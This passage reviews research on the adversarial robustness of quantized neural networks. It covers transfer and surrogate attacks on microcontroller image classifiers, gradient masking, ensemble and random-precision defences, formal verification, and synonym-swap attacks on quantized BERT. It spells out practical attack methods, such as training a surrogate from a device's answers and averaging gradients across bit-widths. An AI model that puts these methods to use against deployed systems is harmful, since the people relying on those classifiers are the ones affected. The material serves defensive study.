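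The gradients of the two networks may also point in different directions. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the source network's gradient $g_S$ and the target's gradient $g_T$:

$$\cos(g_S, g_T) = \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|_2\,\|g_T\|_2}.$$

The cosine between the source's gradient $g_S$ and the target's gradient $g_T$ is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A small step of length $r$ along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by about $r\,\|g_T\|_2\cos(g_S, g_T)$, so with a cosine of 0.1 it has about a tenth of the effect of an equal step along the target's own gradient. Bernhard and colleagues measured cosines close to 0 between their CIFAR-10 networks at different bit-widths, with the lowest values for the network with 1-bit weights and activations.

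### Transfer between 1, 2, 3 and 32 bits

Bernhard and colleagues transferred BIM adversarial examples between CIFAR-10 networks with quantized weights and activations, using a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. The table's rows list the networks on which they crafted the examples, and each cell gives the target network's accuracy on those examples, in percent.

| Source | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
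|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| Full precision | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| 1-bit | 88 | 66 | 86 | 79 | 86 |
| 2-bit | 30 | 68 | 6 | 39 | 20 |
| 3-bit | 38 | 67 | 35 | 11 | 33 |

Transferred examples are clearly weaker than direct ones, but they still greatly reduce the accuracy of most of these networks, so the difference in precision gives little protection. An attacker with access to only the full-precision network lowers the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 26%.

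The 1-bit network is an exception both as a source and as a target of transferred attacks. BIM mostly fails on it because of gradient masking, so it yields few successful adversarial examples to transfer. It kept 64% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the full-precision network, but a direct SPSA attack cut its accuracy to 16%.

Rounding the activations doesn't seem to explain the weak transfer at 2 to 4 bits. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, accuracy on BIM examples from the full-precision network was 33%, 29% and 27% at 2, 3 and 4 bits, against 32%, 38% and 26% when the activations were quantized too. Rounding the activations made a large difference only at 1 bit (64% against 28%).

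A simpler explanation is that Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each bit-width instead of rounding one network several ways. Separately trained networks often resist each other's adversarial examples even without quantization. When Lin and colleagues tested a full-precision Wide ResNet on PGD examples generated from a VGG-16 at 8/255, it kept 64% accuracy. Those two networks also differed in architecture, so the comparison isn't an exact control. The missing control is a second full-precision network of the same design, trained from another random seed. If BIM examples also left that network with about 30% accuracy, bit-width would have little to do with the result.

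### 8-bit networks on microcontrollers

Costa and Pinto avoided this problem in *David and Goliath* because their quantized networks were rounded copies of the full-precision ones. They took small networks designed for microcontrollers, quantized them to 8 and 16 bits after training, and configured ten attacks to defeat the full-precision originals. They then ran the four gradient-free attacks directly on the quantized versions with the same settings, using Square Attack in both L2 and L-infinity forms. The last column of this CIFAR-10 table shows the results when they crafted the examples on the full-precision original instead.

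| Attack | Full precision | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

ZOO and Square Attack, which use the network's confidence scores, both do badly on the 8-bit network, and ZOO doesn't fool it on a single extra image. The same attacks do more damage when the attacker runs them on the original network and transfers the resulting images to the 8-bit one, which Costa and Pinto recognise as a sign of gradient masking.

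Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which use only the predicted label, fooled the 8-bit network about as often as the original, but they needed larger perturbations. Boundary Attack's perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.38 on the 8-bit network and 0.19 on the original. Costa and Pinto conclude that images lie farther from the decision boundary at lower precision, and therefore call 8-bit networks generally more robust.

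Their own AutoAttack result contradicts this. With a budget of 0.004, about one pixel level, AutoAttack examples from the original network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 0.004 gives an L2 distance of at most 0.22, so about 78% of the test images had an adversarial example within that distance. Boundary Attack starts from a large perturbation and shrinks it, and on the 8-bit network it evidently stopped far too early.

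### Which attacks transfer

The next table sorts the transferred attacks by the average size of their changes, in pixel levels of 1/255. Each average is the reported total change divided by the 3,072 values in an image. DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner both look for the smallest change that fools the network.

| Attack on the original | Average change | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
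|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.2 levels | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.3 levels | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.7 levels | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 levels | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 1.1 levels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| GeoDA | 3.1 levels | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

The difference between these attacks seems to come from how far they push an image past the decision boundary. DeepFool, Boundary Attack and GeoDA leave it only just on the wrong side. Rounding moves the boundary slightly, and if it is as likely to move one way as the other, roughly half of these examples stop working. This would explain why they fail even at 16 bits, where the network is almost identical to the original. AutoAttack mostly uses its whole perturbation budget, even when a smaller perturbation would work, so its examples can tolerate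 a small shift in the boundary.

The further loss at 8 bits probably comes more from rounding the image than from the network. Costa and Pinto rounded each adversarial image to the target's input format before submitting it. If the 8-bit format has the usual 256 levels, a change of less than half a level rounds back to the original pixel value. Rounding would therefore erase most of DeepFool's changes before the image reached the network's first layer. The original network received unrounded images, with fractions of a pixel level that an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot hold.

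Costa and Pinto attribute the weak transfer to quantization shift and misaligned gradients. On CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, a person-detection dataset, they report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the original's gradients and those of each quantized version. This is hard to believe, because three of the four attacks in AutoAttack follow the original's gradients, and their examples work almost perfectly on the quantized versions. A 16-bit copy whose predictions nearly always match the original's also shouldn't have a gradient at right angles to the original gradient, so the measurement may be at fault. On their third dataset, photographs of coffee plants, the similarity was 0.99.

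### A surrogate trained on the device's answers

The attackers in *Breaking TinyML* know much less. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues assume that someone has temporary access to a device, can feed images into it in place of its camera, and can see only which class it predicts. The attack has two steps:

1. The attacker submits 50,000 unlabelled images of the right kind, records the predicted classes, and trains a full-precision surrogate network on them. On CIFAR-10 the surrogates agreed with the target on 83 to 84% of images.
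2. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, where the gradients are exact, and transfers the results to the device.

With PGD at 8/255, this lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and the full-precision version's from 84.8% to 40.2%. A difference of two points on 1,000 test images could easily be chance. Huckelberry and colleagues note that their examples transfer equally well to both networks, in contrast to the earlier finding of poor transfer.

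The two studies fit together once their attackers are set side by side.

| | Costa and Pinto | Huckelberry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the examples | The target's own full-precision original | A surrogate trained on the target's answers |
| Queries to the target before transfer | None | 50,000, predicted class only |
| Typical change | Often the smallest that works, or about 1/255 | Up to 8/255 |
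| 8-bit accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 5.6% (Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity) to 78.4% (DeepFool) | 38.0% (PGD) |

A perturbation of up to eight pixel levels survives the rounding of the image and leaves plenty of room for a small shift in the decision boundary. The surrogate has a different architecture from the two targets and disagrees with each on about one image in six, so it differs from them far more than they differ from each other. Rounding the target to 8 bits adds very little to the difference between surrogate and target. Costa and Pinto's weak transfer comes from attacks that lack the room to absorb a boundary shift. Their AutoAttack examples, at an eighth of the budget, transferred better than anything in the later study.

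Huckelberry and colleagues also claim that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Their main evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the attack outperforms ZOO and both forms of Square Attack on the 8-bit network but does worse than ZOO and the L-infinity Square Attack on the full-precision one. However, their attack is about equally effective on both networks, and the ranking changes because masking weakens the other attacks at 8 bits. Huckelberry and colleagues also copied the other attacks' figures from Costa and Pinto, who gave the L-infinity Square Attack half the budget.

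One round of 50,000 queries took between half an hour and 3.4 hours on three microcontrollers, after which the attacker can craft any number of adversarial examples offline. By comparison, the L-infinity Square Attack would take an estimated 9 to 68 hours of querying on the same devices.

On Visual Wake Words, the surrogate attack lowered accuracy by only 10 to 13 points. A poor surrogate is a likelier cause than the simple boundary between two classes, which Huckelberry and colleagues consider the main reason. Their surrogate scored about 70 to 72% on the task, while the target scored 85.6%. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network was trained for the same two-class task, yet AutoAttack examples generated on its full-precision original, with perturbations of about one pixel level, reduced its accuracy to 2.2%.

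### Refusing to answer when the networks disagree

If an adversarial example fools a network at only some bit-widths, a device could run the network at several bit-widths and compare the outputs. Bernhard and colleagues combined their full-precision network with its 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit versions. The ensemble returns a prediction only if at least four of the five networks agree on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN.

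The defence's score is the share of adversarial examples that it either refuses or classifies correctly. For examples from the full-precision network, the score is between 41% and 63% on CIFAR-10 and between 65% and 85% on SVHN, depending on the attack. Because the score counts refusals as successes, it does not show how often the defence classifies an example correctly. The reported figures also allow us to separate refusals, correct classifications and misclassifications, as shown here for BIM.

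| Dataset | Refused | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 9% | 56% |
| SVHN | 80% | 5% | 15% |

On SVHN the ensemble detects attacked images quite well but almost never classifies them correctly. On CIFAR-10 it assigns the wrong class to more than half of the attacked images. It also rejects 13% of clean CIFAR-10 images and gets 90% of the rest right, so it classifies about 78% of all clean images correctly, compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone.

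Bernhard and colleagues present the ensemble as exploratory and say it is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model. Such an attacker would craft examples that fool at least four of the networks at once.

### Voting between precisions: EMPIR

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, proposed an ensemble that always answers. It contains one full-precision network and two with at most 4 bits, each trained from different random weights, and the class with the most votes wins. The idea is that the full-precision network keeps clean accuracy high while the other two resist attacks. Low-bit networks take little room, so the whole ensemble needs less than 25% more memory and computation than the full-precision network alone. (That is no help on a chip that runs only quantized networks.)

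On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255) for every attack except Carlini-Wagner, they reported these accuracies.

| Network | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision alone | 74.54% | 13.38% | 10.28% | 11.97% | 10.69% |
| EMPIR | 72.56% | 48.51% | 20.45% | 24.59% | 13.55% |
| PGD adversarial training | 73.55% | 12.62% | 12.45% | 10.97% | 8.52% |

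EMPIR gains an average of 15.2 points across the four attacks. Most of that comes from Carlini-Wagner, and the gain under PGD is less than three points. ImageNet shows the same pattern, with an average gain of 10.5 points but only 1.5 under PGD.

The other rows also suggest that the attacks were weak. An undefended network should have close to zero accuracy at 26/255, since others have zero at 8/255, yet this one keeps 10.69%. On CIFAR-10, BIM and PGD used the same budget, step size and number of steps, and differ only in PGD's random start. The random start lowers EMPIR's accuracy by 11 points, as one would expect if BIM often got stuck near the original image. The adversarially trained network does worse under PGD than the undefended one. Sen and colleagues trained it on perturbations of up to 0.3, three times the test budget and far more than is usual for CIFAR-10, so outperforming it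 is very weak evidence of robustness.

In a control experiment on MNIST under FGSM, three low-precision networks voting together scored 56.9%, while three full-precision ones scored 31%, so voting alone doesn't account for the gain. But rounding activations can distort the gradients FGSM uses, so the attack may simply have been weaker against the low-precision networks.

A vote has no gradient, so Sen and colleagues had to choose a substitute. They averaged the gradients of the networks that had voted for the winning class:

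$$g = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y),$$

where $V$ is the set of those networks. This is a reasonable first attempt, with a weakness. A network with very large class scores has a gradient near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the average and the attack neglects it, although its vote counts as much as any other. An attacker could rescale each network's gradient to the same length, or maximise the smallest of the three losses.

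In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed an attack for each of thirteen published defences, including EMPIR, and circumvented them all. Many of the original evaluations had already tried to adapt their attacks to the defence, as Sen and colleagues did with the averaged gradient. EMPIR's reported gains should therefore count as results against those four attacks, not as evidence of robustness.

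### Choosing the precision at random

*Double-Win Quant* (Fu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scheme that runs only one network on each image, whereas an ensemble runs all of its networks. It relies on their finding that attacks transfer poorly between precisions of a single adversarially trained network. The scheme trains one set of shared weights with adversarial QAT, using a random bit-width for each batch. The device then picks a new random bit-width for every input, so an attacker doesn't know which version will process the image. Fu and colleagues reported that this made quantized networks much more robust than full-precision ones.

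Randomly switching precision offers less protection if the attacker can try again. Suppose a device chooses equally at random among five bit-widths for each input, and an adversarial example fools only one of them. The example fails four times out of five on average, but if the attacker submits it ten times, it has an 89% chance of working at least once.

A better attack fools all the bit-widths together. For $K$ bit-widths, with $\theta_b$ for the weights rounded to bit-width $b$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

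$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b} L(\theta_b,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Athalye and colleagues broke random defences by averaging gradients over many random draws. This average is easier to calculate when the defence varies only the precision, because there are only a few bit-widths to draw from. With five bit-widths, an attacker can calculate the exact average with five gradient passes per step.

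This is possible even when the gradients are misaligned. If the $K$ gradients have the same length and are all at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with each one, which is 0.45 for five bit-widths. A small step along the average then has 45% of the full effect on every version, whereas a step along one version's gradient has the full effect on that version and none on the other four. More steps can make up some of the difference.

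The averaged attack can do no more damage to any one version than the best attack on that version alone, so the randomised network's accuracy can't fall below the average robust accuracy of the separate versions. If adversarial training gives each version 45% robust accuracy, random switching keeps at least 45% on a single submission. Any accuracy above that depends on how hard it is to fool several versions with one perturbation. Testing with PGD at one randomly chosen precision can't measure this, because it optimises the perturbation against only one version.

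Sen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that averaging gradients works across precisions. Their PGD attack averaged gradients over networks of different bit-widths, and under this attack EMPIR scored less than three points above a single network. Those networks were trained separately and without adversarial training, so the result may not carry over to shared weights.

### Patches

A patch attack changes only a small part of the image, but the attacker can set the pixels there to any value, as with a printed sticker. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a licence plate that hides a car from a parking monitor, although they tested only faint changes to whole images. A patch that works on one device could work on every device running the same network.

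Rounding is unlikely to absorb the large changes made by an adversarial patch. A patch covering 5% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 154 values. If each starts at mid-grey, the attacker can change it by up to half the full range, and a unit with weights of size $m$ shifts by up to $77m$. Changing the whole image by 8/255 gives a similar maximum shift of $96m$, but each change in the patch is about 16 times as large. Consistent with this, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique found that patches transfer well between bit-widths, with success rates above 70% even on 2-bit networks.

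Their defence, QADT-R, crafts patches against the quantized network as it trains and includes them in the training data. It also varies the bit-width during training, so that the network doesn't become dependent on one quantization grid, and perturbs the gradients in a controlled way to make patches harder to optimise. They report an attack success rate up to 25% lower than with earlier defences, including Double-Win Quant.

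That figure is difficult to interpret because the third measure disturbs gradients, which may stop the attacker from finding a working patch even though such patches still exist. The same study's PGD results already looked too high for networks that had no adversarial training. It would be useful to test the defence against patches crafted on an undefended network, and against a patch optimised over all the bit-widths at once.

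## Proving robustness before or after quantization

When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no perturbation of that image within the budget changes the network's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

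Gradient masking can inflate the upper bound on robust accuracy that attacks provide, but not the lower bound from a proof, because a valid proof covers every perturbation, including those a gradient attack misses. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), for instance, two gradient-based attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of ordinary ResNets but barely reduced that of quantized ones. The paper attributes this to gradient masking. A certificate could show how much of the quantized networks' apparent robustness was real.

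A robustness proof holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. Most verification tools assume exact real numbers, so a proof made before quantization does not cover the quantized network that runs on the device.

### How rounding one weight can break a proof

Suppose that a classifier has two inputs and computes the score $0.69x_1 - 0.4x_2$. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. For a cat image with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.7$, the score is 0.065. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 does the most damage by lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ by the full amount, so the lowest possible score is

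$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2|) = 0.065 - \tfrac{8}{255}\times 1.09 \approx 0.031.$$

This is still positive, which proves that the image is safe. The table shows the effect of rounding the weights to grids of different spacing. The second weight, −0.4, lies on all three grids, so only the first weight changes.

| Grid step | First weight | Clean score | Lowest score under attack |
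|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.69 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.082 |

With a step of 0.2, the network still classifies the clean image correctly, but an attacker can now make it classify the cat as a dog. Testing on clean images wouldn't reveal this. With a step of 0.4, which saves about one more bit, an attacker can no longer do this, because the weight happens to round in a helpful direction.

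*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that rounding activations can have the same effect. Its example network has one input, four hidden units and two outputs, and all its weights can be represented exactly at every precision tested. For one input, the network is robust with one or three bits after the binary point but vulnerable with two. For another input, it is robust only with two. A proof of robustness at one bit-width therefore does not guarantee robustness at a higher or lower one.

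### How often a proof survives

Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often this matters in practice. They trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits and checked the robustness of each version exactly. The perturbation budget was one pixel level for the first 200 test images and two for the next 100. They also ran a verifier on the real-number network and attacked every version with iterative FGSM (also called BIM). The table covers the 244 images for which every method finished in time.

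| Bits | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Robust before rounding, vulnerable after | Vulnerable, but missed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Full precision | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | 0% |

At 6 bits, 25% of the images were vulnerable, but clean accuracy had also fallen by 21 points. If clean errors count as vulnerable, as the figures suggest, the network misclassified most of those images without any attack. The gap between clean and robust accuracy stays between 2.9 and 5.3 points and shows no trend with bit-width. For this network and these tiny perturbation budgets, quantization seems to have reduced robustness mainly by reducing clean accuracy. The 56 images left out may have been the hardest, so the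 true gaps could be larger.

The last column directly measures how many adversarial examples a gradient attack misses. At 7 bits, the attack missed four of the 33 vulnerable images, and at 10 bits it missed none. These results fit the pattern of severe masking at 1 or 2 bits and little at higher precision, although four images are weak evidence.

*Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also examined how well formal guarantees survive quantization, and found quantized networks 98.6% to 99.7% robust relative to their full-precision counterparts. Giacobbe and colleagues' results for 9- and 10-bit networks are in the same range. Of the 223 images that were robust at full precision, 222 stayed robust at those bit-widths, compared with 216 at 8 bits and 162 at 6. The 2020 paper also found that attacks transferred less often as the perturbations became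 subtler, with the rate falling as low as 52.05%. Costa and Pinto's smallest perturbations also transferred poorly to 8-bit networks.

At 8 bits and above, a robustness proof for the full-precision network is a good guide, but it doesn't guarantee that the quantized network is robust. For a guarantee, an engineer also has to prove that rounding changes every class score by less than half of the correct class's smallest lead under attack.

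*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds how far the outputs of the original and quantized networks can differ over a whole region of inputs. The method passes the region through both networks as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape that keeps track of which values rise and fall together. It treats rounding and clipping as a single step whose output lies within a fixed distance of a straight line.

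In tests on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method's more precise version gave error bounds about 70 to 85% narrower than those of an earlier method, symbolic DRA, at the two smallest input regions. Symbolic DRA gave tighter bounds at larger ones. A simpler version of the method ran nearly 300 times faster than symbolic DRA on average, with reasonable but looser bounds.

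### Verifying the integer network directly

The other option is to quantize first and prove afterwards. Giacobbe and colleagues translate the integer network into a logical formula about bit-vectors, which are strings of bits of fixed length. For every unit, the formula describes the same operations as the hardware:

1. Multiply the inputs by the integer weights and add the products.
2. Shift the result to the right by a few bits, which rescales and rounds it.
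3. Add the bias and clamp the result to the allowed range.

The formula also requires that the input lie within the budget and that the network give the wrong answer. A program called an SMT solver then looks for values that satisfy all these constraints. If it finds some, they are an adversarial example for the exact integer network. If it proves that none exist, the image is certified.

The order of the additions in the formula greatly affected how long the solver took. Hardware adds the products one after another, but when the formula used the same order, the solver ran out of time on every network above 6 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split each sum repeatedly into halves, which gives the same total. The solver then took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, it finished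 only at 6 bits.

Quantized networks are harder to verify partly because of the shape of their activation functions. With real numbers, ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Once the piece is fixed for each unit, the rest is a linear problem that computers solve quickly. An 8-bit activation has up to 256 flat steps, so there are far more cases to check.

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) made the formulas smaller in three ways. They first worked out a range of possible values for every unit and deleted cases that could never occur, such as clipping in a unit that never reaches its limit. They also gave each variable only as many bits as it needed and reused multiplications. For example, if the formula already contains $3x$, shifting its bits one place gives $6x$.

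Their 6-bit test network had four fully connected layers (counting the input) and 52,650 parameters. The table compares the percentage of images for which the solver reached an answer with the percentage for the earlier encoding, using the same underlying solver.

| Budget in pixel levels | MNIST, earlier | MNIST, new | Fashion-MNIST, earlier | Fashion-MNIST, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 50.6 | 87.4 |
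| 2 | 20.2 | 94.9 | 7.8 | 81.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 74.0 | 2.3 | 62.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 55.7 | 0.0 | 40.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from deleting impossible cases. Without that step, the solver finished 22.5% of the MNIST problems instead of 81.3%, while removing either of the other two changes affected the result by less than one percentage point. Even with all three changes, and on a network that is tiny by modern standards, the solver left almost half of the MNIST images undecided at a perturbation size of 4/255, half of what most CIFAR-10 studies use.

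Henzinger and colleagues also argued that quantization makes verification harder in principle. Verifying a real-number ReLU network is NP-complete, which means a claimed counterexample is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They proved that verifying quantized networks can be PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

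*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) argues that this result has been widely misunderstood. It attributes the extra hardness to the fact that the 2020 paper states the property to prove in a bit-vector language, which can express more than simple linear conditions. The 2020 proof also uses numbers whose length doubles with each additional logical variable of a certain kind, so ten such variables require 1,024 bits. The 2026 paper also shows that when the precision is fixed, the problem remains NP-complete whether the property is stated in the bit-vector language or in simple linear conditions. There is therefore no theoretical reason to put verification for an 8-bit chip in a harder class than verification at full precision, although existing solvers handle the quantized case less well.

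### Training a network that is easy to certify

A network is easier to verify if it was trained with verification in mind. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, make the robustness proof part of QAT using interval bound propagation, which replaces every value in the network with a lower and an upper bound that hold for all perturbations within the budget.

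For example, a unit might have two integer inputs, 10 and 6, and an attacker can change each by 1. The weights are 3 and −2, the bias is 4, the layer divides its result by 4, and the output must lie between 0 and 15.

1. The centre of the result is $3 \times 10 - 2 \times 6 + 4 = 22$.
2. The attack can move it by at most $|3| \times 1 + |-2| \times 1 = 5$, so it lies between 17 and 27.
3. Dividing by 4 gives 4.25 and 6.75, which this scheme rounds down to 4 and 6.
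4. Both bounds are within the allowed range, so clamping changes nothing, and the next layer receives the interval from 4 to 6.

Rounding causes no trouble here because it never reverses the order of two numbers. If a value lies between two bounds before rounding, it lies between the rounded bounds afterwards. At the last layer, the image is certified if the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound:

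$$\underline{y}_{\text{correct}} > \overline{y}_k \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

For each class that violates this condition, the training loss adds a penalty the size of the overlap. As in ordinary QAT, the STE passes gradients through the rounding. The budget rises slowly from 0 to 4 pixel levels, since large intervals at the start would make training unstable.

The intervals can be much too wide. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 4 and 6, their difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the units as independent, so it puts the difference between −2 and 2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the bounds can fail to prove that a safe image is safe.

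Lechner and colleagues therefore added a search. If the bounds don't certify an image, the verifier runs PGD to look for an adversarial example. If PGD finds none, the verifier splits the region of possible inputs in half and checks each half. The inputs are integers, so the splitting must eventually end with a definite answer, but this could take a very long time. Most of the success came from the training, since with a limit of 20 seconds per image, splitting reduced the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images at 4 pixel levels only from 19.23% to 18.51%.

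The table compares the certified accuracy of their 8-bit networks with the figures for the solver that Henzinger and colleagues developed.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 1 level | MNIST, 4 levels | Fashion, clean | Fashion, 1 level | Fashion, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, 6-bit network | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Interval training, 8-bit network | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

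The solver's 99% exceeds its network's clean accuracy because it comes from a subset of the test images. Its 53% at 4 levels mostly reflects the time limit, since the solver reached an answer on only 55.7% of those images, and nearly all the answers were proofs of robustness. The large gap at 4 levels therefore doesn't mean that the solver's MNIST network was much less robust. The networks trained on intervals were larger, and training had made them easy to verify.

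On CIFAR-10, this approach did not produce a network that was both accurate and certifiably robust. Lechner and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. With strong weight decay, the network classified 30.0% of clean images correctly and had 22.4% certified accuracy at 4 levels. Weak weight decay raised clean accuracy to 83.1% but reduced certified accuracy to zero. Larger networks were also accurate but had no certified robustness.

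Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to clipping. During training, the bounds of many units widened until they reached the ends of the quantizer's range, where the gradient is zero, even though the units' actual values stayed inside it. Without a gradient, training could not tighten those bounds. Full-precision networks with ordinary ReLU don't have this problem at the upper end, because their activations have no upper limit. Lechner and colleagues suggest that a quantizer whose range adapts to the bounds might help.

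### Certifying a vote

Randomized smoothing avoids reasoning about the inside of the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If one class wins by a large enough majority, a small change to the original image can't overturn the vote. With $\sigma$ for the strength of the noise and $p$ for a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote, the result is safe against any perturbation with an L2 size below

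$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the winner has at least 90% of the vote, $R$ is about $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$.

The usual version of randomized smoothing adds noise with continuous values, which integer-only chips can't process. Rounding the noise would invalidate the proof, because rounded noise no longer follows the bell curve that the proof assumes. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) instead draws the noise from a discrete bell curve, whose values all lie on a grid, and proves a matching guarantee. The device can look up the values of $\Phi^{-1}$ in a table prepared in advance, so it needs only integer arithmetic.

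They used QAT to train 8-bit networks on noisy images, with ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs. Both networks are far bigger than solvers can handle. Certified accuracy was similar to that of full-precision smoothing, with small losses in a few cases. Their formula for certified accuracy excludes images on which the vote was too close to certify, so the figures are higher than they would be if calculated over the whole test set.

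The guarantee has a small chance of error because it relies on a sample of votes. For CIFAR-10, Lin, Lou and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and limited the chance of a false certificate to 0.1%. At 8 bits, this took 55.8 seconds per image on a desktop processor, compared with 194.4 seconds at full precision. On an iPhone 11, full precision took more than eight minutes per image. Quantization made smoothing three or four times faster in these tests, but on a phone that speedup is much smaller than the slowdown from classifying each image 100,000 times.

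The certified perturbations are also small by the standards of L-infinity attacks. A radius of 0.32 allows every value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by only about 1.5/255. With the same noise, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would give a radius of about 0.95, or 4.4/255 per value. Stronger noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify.

An advantage of randomized smoothing is that its proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it applies equally well at 8 bits, at 4 bits or with unevenly spaced quantization levels. But the votes must come from the quantized network, because votes from the full-precision network certify only that network.

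## Why published studies disagree

Robustness certificates cover only small networks or small perturbation budgets, so most claims about quantization and robustness are still based on attacks, and those claims conflict. Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to whether each study used robust optimisation and at which stage. This explains how robust a quantized network is well, but it explains much less well whether using fewer bits makes a network easier or harder to fool, which is the point in dispute. The perturbation budget and the strength of the attack explain more of that disagreement.

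### A large gain for text classifiers

One of the biggest reported gains in robustness is for text classifiers. In *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024) rounded two language models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, to 8 bits after training. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews or the emotion in tweets. Three attacks (TextFooler, PWWS and PSO) swapped words for synonyms to change the models' answers. On average, the quantized models scored 18.68 points higher under attack than the originals. On one set of film reviews, BERT's accuracy under PWWS rose from 12.00% to 55.70% after quantization.

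These figures probably measure how well the attacks transfer. Neshaei and colleagues generated one set of adversarial sentences and gave it to both versions of each model. They apparently crafted the sentences on the unquantized versions, which score close to zero on many of them. Attacks like these usually stop at the first sentence that changes the answer, so the sentence lies just across the decision boundary. Costa and Pinto found that adversarial images of this kind often failed even on a 16-bit copy of the network. An attack aimed directly at the quantized BERT might do as much damage as the attack on the original.

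Testing the original model on adversarial sentences crafted on the quantized one would help to settle this. If those sentences also failed, the original would look like the more robust model, and the gain would be weak evidence that rounding improves robustness.

The same problem may affect their claim that quantization protects better than adversarial training. Under TextFooler on tweets, the quantized BERT scored 19.90% and an adversarially trained BERT 5.25%. If the adversarially trained model was tested on sentences crafted against itself, its test was harder. Its adversarial training was also light, because it used attacked versions of only a tenth of the training data, and these were generated once and not updated as the model changed.

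### The studies side by side

The table lists this result alongside those of the main image studies. "Normal" means that quantization started from a normally trained network, and "both" means weights and activations.

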